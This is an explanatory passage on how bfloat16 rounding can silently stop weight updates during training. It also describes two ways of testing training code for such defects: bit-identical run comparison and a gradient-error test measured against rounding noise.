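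Rounding can stop a model from learning. Wen and colleagues found a training program that stored weights in bfloat16 and added each update directly to them. With a learning rate of 0.000005, 92 percent of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same, yet the loss looked normal. Near 0.02, for instance, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so when a typical update, about the size of the learning rate, is added to a weight, the sum rounds back to the original weight. Over the real numbers, this program is equivalent to one that stores its weights more precisely, so a proof of that equivalence would not reveal the problem.

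The strictest alternative is to require identical bits. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) aligns two training runs this way to find the first operation where they diverge. Any change in the order of addition can change the bits, so the method works better for comparing runs of nearly the same program than for comparing two different libraries.

Wen and colleagues instead measure how large the rounding differences normally are. Their system, which Amazon uses in production, compares the gradients from one training step with those from a reference implementation. The relative error is the distance between the two gradients divided by the length of the reference gradient. The system also measures this error between two runs of the same program, and between a 16-bit and a 32-bit run of the reference. A component fails if its error is more than four times the larger of these two errors.

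This test and other checks found 61 problems, 32 of which caused no visible failure, in three training frameworks and five models. In the tests that Wen and colleagues examined, programs without known defects stayed within 3.44 times the noise level, and the defective programs that failed reached at least 4.35 times. The limit of four times the noise level is close to both figures, and a defect whose effect is smaller than the rounding noise would pass.
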